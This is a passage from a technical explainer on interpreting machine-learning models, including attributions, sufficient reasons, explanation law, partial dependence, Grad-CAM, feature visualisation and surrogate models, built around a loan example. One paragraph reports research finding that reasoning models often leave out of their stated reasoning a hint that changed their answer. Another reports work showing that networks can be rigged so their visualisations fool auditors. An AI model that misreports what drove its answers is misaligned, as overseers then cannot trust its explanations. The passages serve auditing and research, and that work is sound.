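| missed payment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| low income and missed payment | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| high debt and missed payment | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

With a required precision of 0.95, the anchor is "high debt and a missed payment". Adding low income would halve the coverage and gain nothing.

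A larger model has too many possible rules to check them all. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the inventors of anchors, describes a method that builds the rule one condition at a time, adding whichever condition raises precision the most. For Ana, the search would start with either the debt or the missed payment, then add the other. The program estimates precision by sampling altered cases and running the model on them. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that coverage can take a lot of computation to measure, so the standard software looks for the shortest sufficiently precise rule instead. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, warns that the method has to cut continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. An anchor such as "debt above 4,000" may reflect where somebody made the cut.

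A sufficient reason meets a stricter standard, because it permits no exceptions and contains no unnecessary conditions. It is one of the minimal guaranteeing sets that define logical relevance. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) lists "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" as other names for it. Ana's refusal has one sufficient reason, the same as her anchor. Because a sufficient reason has no exceptions, two people who share one must get the same decision, as *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves. If Ana finds another applicant with high debt and a missed payment who got the loan, she knows that either the lender's explanation is wrong or the lender didn't apply the same model to both of them.

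Anchors and sufficient reasons can differ when features are correlated. Suppose again that half of all applicants have both high debt and a missed payment, and the rest have neither. Among actual applicants, "high debt" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2, so it is an anchor by itself. It isn't a sufficient reason, because the formula would accept someone with high debt and no missed payment. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) lets the user exclude impossible combinations, which can make reasons shorter. This is safe if the combination can't occur, but if the lender has merely never seen it, the next applicant may be an exception to the rule.

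Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are closely connected, because a change can reverse a decision only if it breaks every sufficient reason. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has a missed payment together with either high debt or a low income. Ana's refusal has two sufficient reasons: the missed payment with the debt, and the missed payment with the low income. She can break both by removing the missed payment, or by removing both the debt and the low income. Removing only the debt would not reverse the refusal. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) works through a refusal with the same structure and calls the sets of facts that could be removed to reverse it "necessary reasons".

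This connection also provides the test for discrimination that a single counterfactual can't. If every sufficient reason for a decision includes a protected feature, changing protected features alone could reverse the decision. If only some of the reasons include one, that decision doesn't depend on protected features, but *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) shows that the model must make a biased decision about somebody else. An auditor therefore needs all the reasons, but a single decision can have exponentially many. For some models, a compact logical formula can represent them all without listing each one. With many features, even one reason may be too long for a person to take in.

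### Similar cases and training data

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count examples as a common form of explanation. The lender could show Ana a real applicant like the friend in the earlier example, who got a loan because he had little debt. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, distinguishes this kind of explanation from a counterfactual because both of the cases it compares really happened. He thinks it is important to point out the difference between the cases as well as show them, and mentions a study in which some intensive-care clinicians asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

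Choosing a similar case requires a measure of similarity. If the measure counts features the model ignores, the nearest case may be one the model treats quite differently. Comparing the model's internal representations of the cases avoids this, but Ana may then not see why the two cases are alike. A real case also contains somebody else's data, which the lender may not be allowed to show her.

A prototype is a case chosen to represent a whole group, such as a typical refused applicant. Some models make predictions by comparing each instance with stored prototypes, so the prototypes are part of the computation. Other prototypes come from a separate procedure that summarises the data, and these show what is typical of a group without showing which features matter to the prediction. If most applicants with both high debt and a missed payment also have a low income, the typical refused applicant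 will have a low income too, and Ana could easily conclude that her income was a reason for the refusal.

Influence functions estimate how much each training case contributed to a prediction. Suppose the lender sets the score for each profile to the default rate among past borrowers with that profile. Ten past borrowers had Ana's profile and seven of them defaulted, so she scores 70. Removing one of the defaulters would make the rate six in nine and lower her score to 66.7, while removing one of the three who repaid would raise it to 77.8. Borrowers with other profiles don't affect her score.

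Training a large model again without each case would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics to avoid it. For *n* training cases, removing case *i* changes the prediction by about

(1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

Here ∇Lᵢ describes how the model's error on case *i* changes as the model's weights change, ∇f(x) does the same for the prediction, and H describes the curvature of the average error over all the training cases. In the lender's case, the approximation estimates that the prediction falls by 3 points if a defaulter is removed and rises by 7 if someone who repaid is removed. The exact changes are 3.3 and 7.8 points.

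The approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average error and that removing one case moves the weights only slightly. Large neural networks are often not trained all the way to a minimum, so the estimates can be much less accurate for them. Even exact influences don't show which of Ana's features mattered. They are more useful for finding errors in the data. If one of the seven defaulters had actually repaid, correcting that record would lower Ana's score to 60.

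### Explanations in words

The simplest way to explain a prediction in words is to put a computed result into a fixed sentence, such as "You would have got the loan without your high debt." Such a sentence is as faithful as the result it reports. A language model can write something more natural and adapt it to the reader, but it can also add reasons that the computation doesn't support.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts and propose systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense instead of how an algorithm reached it. A nurse deciding whether to follow a recommendation may well need medical reasons more than SHAP values. But such an explanation is closer to a justification, because a good medical reason for a dose isn't evidence that the model used it.

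When a language model makes the decision itself, people can simply ask it why. Researchers test its answer by changing the input. Suppose a lender gives written applications to a language model, which refuses Ana and gives her missed payment as the reason. A tester can do two things:

1. Remove the stated reason and check whether the decision changes. If the model still refuses Ana when her record is clean, the missed payment wasn't necessary for the refusal.
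2. Change something that the explanation doesn't mention, such as her name, and check whether the decision changes. If it does, the explanation left out something that affected the decision.

The tester has to run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Failing the first test also doesn't prove an explanation wrong. If Ana's debt was enough for a refusal by itself, the missed payment may still have been a reason, even though removing it changes nothing. Passing both tests shows only that the explanation fits the changes the tester tried.

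Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a version of the second test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not hold for current systems, but they show that a model can write out detailed reasoning and omit something that changed its answer.

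### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this wasn't a binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that people are entitled to one. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

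The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have led to a different result could be appropriate, which is what a counterfactual does. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

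In an earlier case, C-634/21, the Court decided that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A scoring firm therefore can't avoid these duties just because the lender makes the final decision to refuse credit. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides for explanations of decisions that involve certain high-risk systems, where other EU law doesn't already do so.

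A single counterfactual doesn't meet the requirement to describe which data a company used, and how. "Without your high debt, you would have got the loan" leaves out the fact that the lender also used Ana's income. An attribution based on conditional Shapley values can have the opposite problem and give credit to data that the model never used. A better answer for Ana would be that the lender used her income, debt and payment record, that it refused her because she had both high debt and a missed payment, and that a higher income would not have changed the decision.

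Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons if it provides a statement of reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your risk was 70" would be insufficient. The regulation's official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons and doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

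The commentary also describes ways of choosing the reasons from a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. These are attributions with different references. Both assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true of the 20 points Ana gets for having both high debt and a missed payment.

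A lender that chose its reasons by Shapley value could list all three of Ana's features, including her income, which made no difference to the refusal. She would not learn from the list that reducing her debt would be enough to change the decision, but she would find out that the lender has a missed payment on record, which she could dispute if it is wrong.

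## Visualisation: plots of model behaviour and heat maps

Ana needs an explanation of one decision, but a lender checking its own model has to see how the model treats everybody. Visualisation shows part of a model's behaviour as a picture, such as a curve, a coloured map or a synthetic image. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, observes that a good picture replaces a demanding mental task with a perceptual one. For example, a trend is easier to see as a rising line than to find in a table of a thousand scores.

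Anyone who makes a plot or heat map chooses which quantity to calculate and how to draw it, and either choice can mislead. A neat curve may show an average that doesn't describe any applicant, and correct numbers can give a different impression under another colour scale.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. A program sets that feature to a value *z* for every case in the data, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions:

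PD(z) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(z, rᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of cases and rᵢ is case *i*'s values for the other features. Repeating this for other values of *z* gives the rest of the curve.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve, f(z, rᵢ), for each case instead of averaging. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and the partial dependence curve is their average. If all eight loan profiles are equally common, the curves for high debt are as follows.

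| Other features | Without high debt | With high debt | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| low income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| missed payment | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| low income and missed payment | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| average (partial dependence) | 25 | 45 | 20 |

The average rises by 20, which hides the interaction between debt and missed payments. The individual curves show the interaction because they are not parallel. In an additive model, the curves for a feature differ only in height.

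An average can hide an effect almost completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which each unit increase in one feature lowered the outcome by 5 if a second feature was negative and raised it by 5 otherwise. They trained boosted trees on these cases. The partial dependence plot for the first feature was almost flat, as if the feature didn't matter, but the individual curves clearly sloped up or down.

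With many cases, the curves overlap and become hard to read. Subtracting each curve's starting value can help, because the curves then all begin at zero. The four loan curves become two lines, one ending at 10 and the other at 30. Colouring each curve by a second feature can show why they separate. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a model of house prices around Boston, where the average curve for home age was nearly flat. The predicted price tended to rise with age in areas whose homes had many rooms, and to fall in areas whose homes had few.

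### What correlated features do to the plots

Suppose again that half of the applicants have both high debt and a missed payment, and the other half have neither. Partial dependence makes the interventional choice about the other features, so the plot for debt still rises from 25 to 45. But the plot relies on applicants who don't exist, such as people with high debt and no missed payment.

A marginal plot uses the conditional approach, averaging predictions only over cases that have the value in question. Its fault is easiest to see by comparing the original lender with the earlier one that ignores debt but gives every actual applicant the same score as the original does.

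| Plot for debt | Without high debt | With high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, original lender | 25 | 45 |
| Partial dependence, lender that ignores debt | 40 | 40 |
| Marginal plot, either lender | 15 | 65 |

The marginal plot rises by 50 points even for the lender that ignores debt, because people with high debt have also missed payments.

Individual curves also pass through combinations of feature values that don't occur. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's real value with a dot, so readers can at least see how far the curve extends from it.

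Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced, reduce both problems by moving each case only a short distance:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, get the model's prediction with the feature at the top of the interval and at the bottom, leaving the other features alone.
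3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. To find the curve's height at *z*, add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing *z*. Then subtract a constant, so that the curve averages zero over the data.

If interval *k* runs from z₍ₖ₋₁₎ to zₖ and contains nₖ cases, the formula is

ALE(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(z₍ₖ₋₁₎, rᵢ) ] − constant

where the first sum runs over the intervals up to *z* and the second over the cases in interval *k*.

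Suppose a lender's score adds 5 points for each thousand owed and 10 for each missed payment, and applicants average one more missed payment for each extra thousand they owe. The marginal plot for debt rises by 15 points per thousand because it combines the effects of debt and missed payments. The ALE plot rises by only 5 points per thousand. For an applicant who owes 2,400, the program compares the scores at 2,000 and 3,000 with the same number of missed payments, so the effect of those payments cancels out.

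Partial dependence would also give 5 here, because the formula holds for every combination. But a model that learns from data may behave oddly where it has no data. Apley simulated 200 cases with two nearly equal features and an outcome of x₁ + x₂². A decision tree with 100 leaves gave partial dependence curves that were badly wrong at low values, because they relied on the tree's predictions for cases unlike any in the data. The marginal plots for the two features looked almost the same, although the true effect is a straight line for x₁ and a curve for x₂. The ALE plots were close to the true effects for both features. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 new datasets of this kind with some added noise. The ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were useless.

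ALE plots also take less computation. They need two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions. Researchers still use ALE in much the same form. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) divides each continuous feature into 20 intervals to plot its effect on a predicted hazard. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses ALE to rank features, because rankings based on the interventional and conditional choices often differ drastically when features are highly correlated.

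ALE works only if the intervals are short enough to stay near real cases. A yes/no feature has a single step, from no to yes. If every applicant has both problems or neither, that step leads to a combination that doesn't exist, and the ALE plot for debt rises by 20, just as the partial dependence plot does. ALE curves are averages, so they can also hide interactions. If a model multiplies two correlated features, partial dependence gives each a flat line, while ALE gives each a curve. Apley considers the choice between these largely academic, because neither makes sense without a plot of the two features together.

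### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A heat map colours the parts of one image according to how much they contributed to a prediction. This works for photographs, where a curve for each feature is no use because a single pixel means little by itself. Many attribution methods can calculate the contributions. One of the most widely used is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016).

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns at every position in an image. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, and each grid records where one pattern occurs and how strongly. The method uses the last of these layers, where the patterns are complex enough to be parts of objects but the grids still preserve their positions:

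1. Run the image through the network and keep the last layer's feature maps, A¹, A² and so on.
2. Choose a class, such as "tiger cat", and calculate the gradient of its score *y* at every position in every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The result, αₖ, estimates how much more of pattern *k* would raise the score.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative totals with zero:

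   L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, turn the numbers into colours, and lay them over the image.

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1. A position where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A position where their values are 0 and 4 gets −4, which is set to zero, so it looks irrelevant in the heat map even though it counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they want to show only the evidence for a class, and because the maps sometimes highlight other things without this step.

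In the networks they used, the last layer's grids were 14 by 14, so the whole heat map comes from 196 numbers. The soft outlines come from enlarging the map, not from detail that the network found.

A heat map also doesn't show which features of a region mattered. If the map highlights the cat, the network may have used its stripes, its ears or its colour. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a Grad-CAM map can locate the cat without making clear why the network called it a tiger cat. To address this, they multiply the map by the output of guided backpropagation, which brings out details such as stripes and pointed ears. But this combination failed the randomisation test, so the stripes may appear in the result simply because they are in the photograph. A better way to find out whether the stripes mattered is to remove them and run the network again.

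Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps locate objects. They drew a box around the largest region above 15 per cent of a map's maximum and compared it with boxes drawn by people. The error rate was 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for a method based on plain gradients. The maps are useful for finding objects without labelling their positions, but locating objects is a poor test of an explanation. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water rather than the boat.

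### How the display changes what people see

Whoever draws a heat map has to choose a colour scale, and often a threshold below which nothing appears. Raising the threshold can shrink the highlighted area from a whole animal to just its head. People also commonly rescale each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which can make a region that barely affected one prediction look as important as a region that decided another. Smoothing makes a map look more coherent, and Song and colleagues found that it can improve a method's test results without adding any information about the model.

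Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured some of these effects with 90 participants. They drew the same Grad-CAM maps as masks that show only the regions above a threshold, as contour lines, and as heat maps. Each participant saw one kind of display. For each of 60 images, the participant was shown nine versions with different thresholds or colour ranges and selected all those that captured the object well.

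When a map and an object overlapped very little, the kind of display hardly affected whether people accepted the map. As the overlap increased, people accepted more of the contours and heat maps than of the masks. For one polar bear photograph, a participant accepted six of the nine heat maps, while another accepted only three of the nine masks made from the same numbers. The first participant seems to have ignored the dim areas around the bear, which a mask either shows in full or leaves out. People were also more willing to accept a map that extended beyond the object than one that covered too little of it.

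Zhao and colleagues checked only whether a heat map matched an object, not what the network had used for its prediction. But people who judge a network by its heat maps make the same comparison, and their conclusions may depend partly on software settings unrelated to the network.

### Feature visualisation

A heat map concerns one image. Feature visualisation instead creates an image to show what part of a network responds to in general. If *a*(*x*) is how strongly a chosen unit responds to an image *x*, the aim is to find the image with the highest *a*(*x*). *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the usual procedure, which changes the image repeatedly in the direction of the gradient:

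x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of each step. The starting image is usually random noise.

This simple version produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit but never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that made the technique popular, describes three kinds of constraint that make the images more natural:

- Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, removes the fine patterns, but it also discourages real edges.
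- Shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step favours patterns that survive such changes.
- Using a second model that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic results, but then it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network and which from the second model.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases. Constraints are needed to make the picture readable, but strong ones may make it show what the designer expects images to look like.

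A single image can also be too specific. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the picture for a unit showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the unit also suggested that it responds to this texture. One showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

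### Synthetic images or real examples

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images can be more informative than the photographs that excite a unit most, because they separate what causes the response from what merely tends to appear with it. Searching a collection of photographs is simpler, but if a unit responds to dogs' heads, the photographs will also contain bodies and grass.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict what excites a unit. Participants saw images that excited a unit strongly and images that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, where chance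 is 50 per cent. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other people. The experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, and the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task easy.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested the claim about causes more directly, by asking participants to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's response. They were right 68 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 60 per cent with no images to help them. Simpler kinds of image helped about as much, so the synthetic ones had no special advantage in showing causes.

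Both studies used the method from 2017. *VITAL* (2025) reports that 58 participants found the images from a newer method easier to understand. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the test with covered photographs on 174 people and found that the visualisation method affected how often they were right.

However, the choice between two photographs is a flawed test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the images that most excited each unit with ones from the middle of its range, which contain almost no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60 per cent for one network and 54 per cent for another, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the least exciting images. Earlier researchers had rated the first network as easier to understand, but allowing for these baselines reverses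 the order. The flaw doesn't explain why participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one exciting image, leaving nothing to rule out, participants were right 73 per cent of the time with a photograph and 65 per cent with a synthetic image.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heat maps, then either clicked where the same feature would appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. ("Feature" here means a pattern inside the network, not an input.) Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into patterns that are each meant to represent one idea.

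The analysis covered 13,400 answers from 377 people about six networks. On the clicking task, where random clicking would score 50, a network trained conventionally on labelled photographs scored 86. Four foundation models (networks built for general use) of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Networks whose features covered small, definite areas scored higher. The score compares each click with a heat map, so it is reliable only if the map is, although a second attribution method gave broadly the same ranking of networks. Accuracy at classifying images did not predict how well people understood a network, but six networks are too few to rule out a connection.

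### When a picture of the extremes is reliable

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualisations show anything. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. A unit might still respond to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation would show a doughnut. Changing the visualisations for every unit in the last layer reduced accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy. An auditor therefore can't rely on feature visualisations if the developer has a reason to cheat.

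Most developers don't tamper with their networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic picture's activations resembled those of cat photographs no more than the activations of photographs of other things did. The similarity increased only towards the end of the network. The researchers tested one visualisation method on one network, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new method repeat the check.

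Their third result is mathematical, and the loan model illustrates it. The nearest equivalent of feature visualisation is to search for the applicants with the highest and lowest risk, which finds Ana's profile at 70 and the all-no applicant at 10. A second lender could give 70 to Ana's profile and 10 to all the others, and a third could give 10 to the all-no applicant and 70 to all the others. Both would have the same extremes as the original lender, but they would give opposite scores to the six profiles in between.

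Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even someone who knows exactly where a function is highest and lowest, and its values there, can't be sure whether its value for a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is true of neural networks in general, and even of functions that only rise as each input rises. We can be sure only under much stronger assumptions, such as that the function is constant, linear with a single input, or known to change very slowly.

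The theorem is consistent with the participants' 82 per cent accuracy, because they were judging photographs from the extremes and didn't need a guarantee. But it means their success may not extend to photographs that excite a unit moderately. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Wide coverage and few dimensions

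A plot can show many cases at once. Ana's attributions could not show the difference between the earlier lenders, North and South, but plots of the points against the amount owed would show it immediately. A developer who didn't think to ask whether more debt could lower the risk might still notice the strange shape of South's curve.

A flat plot can show only one or two features clearly, with perhaps a third in colour. Thirty features form 435 pairs, each of which would need its own plot, and 4,060 groups of three. A pattern that depends on three features may not appear in any of the simpler plots. Somebody has to choose which plots to draw, and can easily miss an interaction that appears only in the others.

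Pictures also give a strong impression of understanding, which may be wrong. When Colin and colleagues asked the participants who described features how confident they were, confidence was highest for DINOv2, one of the foundation models, at 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and on how closely people's descriptions agreed. A developer can guard against false confidence by writing down what a picture implies about a new case before running the model on it.

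## Simplification: describing a complex model with a simpler one

A plot shows only one or two features at a time, but a lender whose model has thirty features may want one description of the whole model. The lender can get one by training a second, readable model to reproduce the first one's predictions. This second model, called a global surrogate, may be a formula, a list of rules or a decision tree. LIME fits a simple model in the same way, but only around one instance.

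The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect cases, either real or generated.
2. Run the complex model on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a readable model to those outputs, ignoring what really happened in each case.
4. Run both models on fresh cases and measure how closely they agree.

The result of the last step is the surrogate's fidelity. For decisions, this is the share of cases in which both models decide the same way. For scores, people often use

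R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − m)²

where *f* is the complex model, *g* is the surrogate and *m* is the average of *f*'s scores. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than giving everyone the average score.

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is how often a model is right about the world. If the lender's model wrongly predicts that a careful borrower will default, a faithful surrogate makes the same mistake. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* lists fidelity and accuracy as separate criteria, but reports that people usually judge a surrogate by comparing its accuracy with the complex model's. This comparison can miss large differences in the models' predictions, because two models that are each right about 90 per cent of borrowers can disagree about 20 per cent of them if they are wrong about different people.

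### A surrogate for the loan model

If all eight loan profiles count equally, the linear formula that best fits the lender's scores is

risk ≈ 5 + 10 × (low income) + 20 × (high debt) + 30 × (missed payment).

This is the formula from the discussion of idealisations. Another possible surrogate is a small decision tree that first checks for a missed payment and, if there is one, then checks debt.

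| Profile | Model | Linear surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| low income | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| high debt | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| low income, high debt | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| missed payment | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| low income, missed payment | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| high debt, missed payment | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| all three | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| R² | – | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The linear formula explains 93 per cent of the variance in the scores and reproduces every decision. But its 20 points for high debt are wrong for everybody, since the true figure is 30 for people who have missed a payment and 10 for those who haven't.

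The tree has a lower R² and leaves out income, but it correctly predicts that Ana's score would fall by 30 points if she cleared her debt. A surrogate with a high R² gives scores close to the model's, but the differences between its scores can still be wrong because the errors can add up. For Ana, the formula's score is 5 points too low with the debt and 5 points too high without it, so it understates the fall by 10 points.

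The unexplained 7 per cent of the variance comes entirely from the interaction between debt and missed payments. A more flexible additive surrogate would not help, because each feature has only two values and a curve can't fit them any better than a straight line.

### How TREPAN extracts a tree from a network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data, because each question divides the cases into smaller groups, and the questions near the bottom depend on very few of them. TREPAN can generate more cases whenever it needs them and get the network's answers. It works as follows:

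1. Replace the real outcomes in the training data with the network's predictions, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a further question could improve fidelity the most. This is the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf.
3. Gather at least 1,000 cases that would arrive there, generating new ones if the training data contain too few.
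4. Find the single yes/no question that best separates the network's classes. Then try to improve it by adding conditions, which gives questions of the form "Are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?"
5. Split the leaf with this question. If nearly all the cases in a new leaf get the same prediction from the network, leave that leaf alone from then on.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches its size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

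As an example of step 2, suppose 40 per cent of cases reach one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time. Only 10 per cent of cases reach a second leaf, where the two agree 50 per cent of the time. The values are 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN splits the second leaf first.

Questions with several conditions can make a tree much shorter. For the lender's decisions, TREPAN would start with a question about debt or one about missed payments, then extend it to "Are at least two of these true: high debt, missed payment?", which reproduces all eight decisions on its own.

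Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four tasks. The percentages in the table come from cases not used to train the network or the tree.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
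| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On the promoter task, the tree predicted the correct answer more often than it matched the network's prediction. The two disagreed on 14.3 per cent of cases, and the accuracy figures imply that the tree was right in about two fifths of those. Being right in these cases raises the tree's accuracy but makes it a less faithful description of the network.

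The trees were also more accurate than trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's trees had 155 questions and were right 90.3 per cent of the time. The number of questions is only a rough guide to readability, though, because one question can contain many conditions. TREPAN's trees for the same task had 10 questions but 36 conditions.

When TREPAN generates a case, it draws each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. This is the interventional choice, so its trees may partly describe how the network treats combinations of values that no real applicant has.

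### Later trees, curves and formulas

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate more realistic cases by first fitting a statistical model to the training data. In twelve comparisons, their trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, another standard program. They also prove that as the number of generated cases grows, their method converges on the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited cases. That tree may still differ from the complex model.

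In practice, reaching even that tree may take a very large number of cases. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. With 2,000 generated cases per split, two extracted trees had the same question in 52 per cent of corresponding places. With 20,000, the figure was 67 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an older method.

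This counts against their claim that a tree that approximates a complex model well "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model". Several different trees can approximate the same forest, and the forest doesn't compute its answer the way any one of them does. A surrogate can also have high fidelity when the original model is inaccurate. This forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an F₁ score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of only 0.24.

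Some models have an exact surrogate. Vidal and Ferry report that Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any random forest or set of boosted trees into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. Finding that tree can take a lot of computation, since even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard.

Other surrogates consist of one curve for each feature. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) fits such curves to a neural network's outputs by choosing the functions hᵢ that minimise the average of

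(f(x) − h₁(x₁) − … − hₙ(xₙ))²

over the cases. An additive surrogate shows the whole shape of each feature's effect, but it can't represent interactions unless somebody adds terms for them.

Language models can now write formulas that include such terms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, access to the predictions of 32 models for stroke patients, but not to the models' internals. It wrote formulas made of straight lines, lines that bend at a threshold, and products of two features. Their average R² was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for formulas from a fixed statistical procedure. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas were longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. Liu and Yang acknowledge that such a formula is "not an account that a clinician reads at a glance".

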